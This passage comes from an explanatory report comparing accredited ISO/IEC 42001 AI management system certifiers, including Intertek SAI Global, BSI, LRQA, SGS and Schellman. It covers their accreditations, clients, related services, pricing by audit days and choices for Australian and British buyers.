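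Nexon can therefore tell its customers that Intertek SAI Global has certified its AI management system, but it can't put the 5 Ticks mark on a chatbot or advertise the chatbot as "ISO 42001 certified". Anyone who sees such a claim can report it to the certifier, which has to act on misleading references. The certifier can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certification, publicise the misuse or go to court.

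Given these limits, a serious objection is that a buyer can learn little from the certificate about whether a given AI system is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no pass mark for accuracy, bias or resistance to attack. The client decides which risks it can accept, and the auditors could find every required approval for a medical imaging tool without measuring how often it misses a tumour. Two suppliers could therefore both hold valid certificates even if one's product is much less reliable.

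ISO and IEC wrote the standard to test governance, which covers things that a product test can miss. A test result applies to one version of a system under particular conditions, and the supplier may later change the model, the data or the system's purpose. A working management system makes someone responsible for assessing those changes and dealing with incidents.

That answers the objection that the standard tests the wrong thing, but the certificate is still not a safety test. Good governance should make unsafe releases less likely, but a certificate contains no data on how much less likely. The buyer still needs evidence about the system it intends to use, such as the impact assessment, test results on data similar to the buyer's, known failures and changes since the last test. A certified supplier should have most of these records for any system within the certificate's scope. If it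 can't produce them, the buyer has reason to doubt how well the supplier's management system works.

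## How Intertek compares with other certification bodies

At least ten other certification bodies hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and most of them got it from accreditation bodies other than JASANZ, which accredited Intertek SAI Global. The evidence is strongest in Britain, where anyone can open a certifier's schedule of accreditation. UKAS's schedules for BSI, LRQA, TÜV UK and NQA all list the standard.

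For the others, the evidence comes from the certifiers themselves, their clients or the trade press. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation on 9 March. SGS's *New ANSI ANAB Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), DEKRA (2025) and BSI (2026) announced accreditation by ANAB, and BSI also holds accreditation from RvA. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) names Accredia, the Italian accreditation body. Anthropic, a Schellman client, mentions Schellman's ANAB accreditation in an announcement. False claims of accreditation would be easy to expose, so there is no particular reason to doubt these, but a buyer should still check the register before signing.

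In the table, "by" gives the date of a document that shows the accreditation, which may itself be older.

| Certification body | Accreditation body and date | Source of the evidence | Known clients | Related services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intertek SAI Global | JASANZ, announced July 2025 | Accreditation body | Nexon | Group sells AI² advice, bias testing and training |
| BSI | RvA, by November 2025; UKAS, announced November 2025; ANAB, announced March 2026 | Accreditation body for UKAS; BSI for the others | Sekuro | Training, AI performance assessments, pre-certification |
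| SGS | ANAB, announced April 2025 | SGS | Cedars Digital | Not known |
| DEKRA | ANAB, announced November 2025 | DEKRA | Not known | Readiness and gap assessments |
| LRQA | UKAS, by November 2026 | Accreditation body | ANS Group | Training, gap analysis |
| ISOQAR | UKAS, reported March 2026 | Trade press | Not known | Training |
| TÜV UK | UKAS, by June 2026 | Accreditation body | Not known | Not known |
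| NQA | UKAS, by October 2026 | Accreditation body | Not known | Not known |
| Bureau Veritas | Accredia, by July 2026 | Bureau Veritas | Not known | Not known |
| Schellman | ANAB, by January 2025 | Client | Anthropic, IBM | Not known |
| A Good Certification Group | JASANZ, reported September 2026 | Trade press | Revio | Not known |

### What the accreditations mean for a buyer

BSI has the widest set of accreditations in the table. This helps a company whose customers in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States each insist on their own national accreditation body, but not one whose customers all accept JASANZ. Having more accreditations doesn't show that BSI's audits are stricter, because accredited certifiers everywhere follow the same general rules.

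In September 2025, UKAS described seven certifiers as close to completing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. At least five of them now have it: BSI, LRQA, NQA, TÜV UK and ISOQAR. Intertek Certification Ltd did not have it on 30 October 2026.

In other certification groups, as at Intertek, one company's accreditation does not necessarily cover the others. SGS announced its ANAB accreditation as good for clients around the world, but UKAS's schedule for SGS United Kingdom Limited, dated 13 November 2026, does not list ISO/IEC 42001. DEKRA's accreditation belongs to DEKRA Certification, Inc., one company in a group that works in about 60 countries. TÜV UK belongs to TÜV NORD. TÜV SÜD is a separate business, and its American company was still an ANAB applicant in September 2026.

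UKAS also limits its accreditation by the client's role in relation to AI. The BSI and TÜV UK schedules cover developers, providers, users and producers, while LRQA's omits producers. A producer considering LRQA may want to ask about this before requesting a quote.

The omission could be a mistake, because LRQA's schedule contains at least one other error. Its summary dates the standard 2025, while the detailed entry correctly gives 2023. The entry also names two scheme documents with the same codes and titles as two in BSI's schedule, which looks like a copying error.

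### Why both "first" claims can be true

Intertek SAI Global advertises itself as the first certification body that JASANZ accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI advertises itself as the first that UKAS accredited. JASANZ has confirmed Intertek SAI Global's claim, and UKAS has confirmed BSI's.

Neither accreditation was the first in the world. SGS announced its own three months before Intertek did, and Schellman's was even earlier. The companies' wording makes this easy to miss. BSI calls itself the first body "in the world" that UKAS has accredited, which means only that UKAS accredited it before any other body. In the profile attached to Nexon's press release, Intertek SAI Global uses "world's first" in the same sentence as its own claim, but the phrase describes the standard.

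BMTA, a British trade body for measurement and testing, seems to have misread the news when it reported in January 2026 that UKAS had granted BSI "the world's first accreditation" for certifying AI management systems.

Two other claims need the same care. BSI's "triple accreditation" of March 2026 is a first only for that particular combination of three accreditation bodies. A Good Certification Group's claim to be one of four accredited certifiers worldwide counts only those accredited by JASANZ, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*. A buyer can safely ignore how early a certifier was accredited, because it reflects when the certifier applied.

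### Clients, including the large AI developers

Schellman, an American certifier, has some of the best-known AI developers among its clients. Anthropic states that Schellman Compliance, LLC issued its certificate, and lists the certification among the credentials for its commercial products. *Anthropic bags ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI* (Harshit, 2025) reported the certification in January 2025. IBM names Schellman as the auditor for its Granite models and describes the certification as being for those models, although a certificate to this standard covers the management system behind them.

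According to the software company Anaplan, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft are also certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Anaplan doesn't say which bodies certified them, but the certificates would show this.

A company that trains its own large models might reasonably prefer a certifier that has audited similar companies, and Intertek has no publicly known client of that kind. But having a famous client is only weak evidence that a certifier does good audits, since large companies may choose a certifier for convenience, for example if it already audits their information security.

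Most of the other known clients are technology firms or advisers, for whom the certificate is also a selling point. BSI certified Sekuro, an Australian cybersecurity consultancy, about five weeks before Nexon announced its certificate from Intertek SAI Global (BSI, 2026). Nexon was therefore not the first certified company in Australia, and its own claim was narrower. Revio, a client of A Good Certification Group, advises other companies on AI risk, and Revio's founder told techpartner.news that the company sought certification partly to speak from experience.

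Deloitte advised the Singapore company Cedars Digital, and SGS certified it (Cedars Digital, 2026). Using two unrelated firms avoids the conflict of interest that arises when one group both advises and certifies a company.

### Related services

Like Intertek, other certification bodies sell services alongside the audit. LRQA offers training and gap analysis, DEKRA offers readiness assessments, ISOQAR offers training, and BSI offers courses, AI performance assessments and what it calls pre-certification. ISO/IEC 42006 permits general courses and readiness checks, so these descriptions alone don't suggest a breach.

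Unlike the other certifiers, Intertek openly calls part of AI² "consulting", so its clients have more reason to ask what that work involves. Bureau Veritas's clients also have reason to ask, since it advertises that its teams help organisations to "assess, improve, and certify" their management systems. "Improve" could mean reporting weaknesses, which is ordinary audit work, or recommending solutions, which a certifier is not allowed to do.

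In November 2025, BSI was also being evaluated to become a notified body under the EU AI Act, an organisation officially authorised to assess certain products before they go on sale. It wants to combine these assessments with ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which could interest manufacturers. The assessments and the certification remain separate, and Bureau Veritas points out that the certificate is not legally required.

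### Price and audit length

No reliable public price comparison exists, because certifiers quote for each client individually. Alcumus ISOQAR bases its prices on the number of audit days, the sector, the number of sites and the scope. According to Alcumus' *ISO 9001 Quality Management System (QMS) certification*, which covers a different standard, the company determines the audit length from UKAS criteria and then calculates the price. NQA's *ISO 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System Certification* also offers a tailored quote.

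The number of audit days is easier to compare than the price. Accredited certifiers all calculate it under ISO/IEC 42006, so quotes for the same client and scope should start from about the same figure. A large difference probably means the certifiers made different assumptions.

Suppose a company has 40 people in AI-related roles. One certifier classifies it as a producer and starts from 8.5 auditor days, while another classifies it as a user and starts from 6. At the same daily rate, the second quote would be about 29 per cent lower before expenses, solely because of the classification. If the second certifier's classification is wrong, the company may have to pay for more days later or may get an audit that is too short.

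A buyer should ask each certifier what headcount and role it assumed for the buyer, what adjustments it made, and how many days it allotted to stage 1, stage 2 and each surveillance audit. Each quote should list travel and fees separately. The three-year total is a better basis for comparison than the price of the first audit.

### What buyers cannot compare

A buyer would most like to know which certifier runs the most thorough audits, but certifiers don't publish the figures that might help, such as how many applicants they refuse, how many nonconformities they find, or how often they suspend a certificate. There is also no public count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by certifier that includes unaccredited certificates.

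Even with those figures, it would be difficult to rank certifiers. A certifier that refuses few clients may be lenient, or its clients may have prepared well and dropped out at stage 1 if they weren't ready. One that records many nonconformities may have more thorough auditors, or its clients may have weaker management systems. A meaningful comparison would also need to account for the size, role and preparation of the companies audited.

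Accreditation sets a minimum standard but doesn't rank the certifiers that meet it. To compare them further, a buyer has to ask questions, such as which kinds of AI the proposed team has examined and whether a past client will talk about the audit. A certifier can't disclose confidential findings, but it can describe the kinds of major nonconformity it has raised.

### BSI's warning and the UK roadmap

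When BSI announced its UKAS accreditation, it warned of a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited AI auditors. The concern is reasonable, since ISO/IEC 42001 does not stop unqualified firms from issuing certificates. But BSI did not say how many such firms there were or give an example of a bad audit, and it was advertising the accreditation that would set it apart from them. It also reported that 26 per cent of business leaders said their organisations were taking steps to align with the standard, which indicates the potential demand for certification.

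Like BSI, LRQA has a financial interest in certification. It expects its AI, digital assurance and cybersecurity services together to bring in £200 million by 2030, at least a fifth of the group's revenue.

A qualified firm can issue an unaccredited certificate. LRQA had certified ANS Group by September 2025, before UKAS had accredited anyone for ISO/IEC 42001, and UKAS later accredited LRQA. BSI's warning doesn't apply to a certificate that Intertek SAI Global issued under its JASANZ accreditation, but it could apply to one from another Intertek company that had no accreditation for the standard.

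The British government is also trying to improve the quality of AI assurance, which involves checking AI systems and how organisations manage them. In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, the government commits to making the field more professional, strengthening skills frameworks, improving information sharing and launching an innovation fund, according to UKAS. These commitments imply that buyers can't yet assume AI assurance is of good quality.

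None of the commitments UKAS lists would require a company to use an accredited certifier. UKAS argues that accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 plays a "vital role" in carrying out the roadmap, but it sells accreditation and so has an interest in that conclusion. The government has also gone beyond management systems. In February 2026 BMTA reported that the National Physical Laboratory would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement under the innovation fund. Better measurement could eventually give buyers evidence about individual AI systems, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide.

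### An Australian company that already uses Intertek

Intertek is a sensible first choice for an Australian company that already has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from Intertek SAI Global and whose customers are mainly in Australia and New Zealand. JASANZ has accredited Intertek to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and the company could combine the two audits so that the auditors examine shared processes, such as document control and management review, only once.

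The company should still get a second quote. A Good Certification Group has the same accreditation as Intertek, though it received it more than a year later. BSI already has an Australian client, but the company would need to ask BSI which accreditation it would use, and check that its own customers accept it. Either rival would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning, so a lower daily rate might not mean a lower total price.

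If a company already uses Intertek, the auditor who knows its information security may have little experience with AI. A company that builds complex AI should ask for a lead auditor who has conducted ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and choose another certification body if Intertek can't provide one. If it has bought AI² advice, it should resolve the conflict of interest before applying. Otherwise, staying with Intertek will probably be simplest, provided the contract specifies JASANZ accreditation.

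### A British supplier that needs UKAS accreditation

If a British software supplier's contract with a customer requires a UKAS-accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Intertek can't supply one, on the latest evidence. Its British company lacks the accreditation, and a certificate under JASANZ accreditation would not meet the contract as written. SGS's British company can't supply one either, for the same reason.

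That leaves BSI, LRQA, TÜV UK and NQA, whose schedules confirm their accreditation, and ISOQAR, which the supplier should look up on the UKAS website. The site may also list newly accredited bodies. The supplier should then check that the certification body's schedule covers the supplier's role. If the supplier is a producer, BSI and TÜV UK are safer starting points than LRQA. It should compare auditors, dates and prices only after these checks.

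Intertek Certification Ltd's UKAS accreditation covers ISO/IEC 27001. If the supplier already has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from Intertek, it could keep Intertek for information security and use another certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, though this would duplicate some audit work. It could also move both to one certifier. Waiting for Intertek to be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 would be risky because neither Intertek nor UKAS has given a date.

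The supplier could also ask its customer to accept JASANZ accreditation. The customer may agree, especially if it wrote "UKAS" to mean "properly accredited". The supplier needs that agreement in writing before it pays for the audit, since it can't rely on an international recognition arrangement to make the customer accept the certificate.
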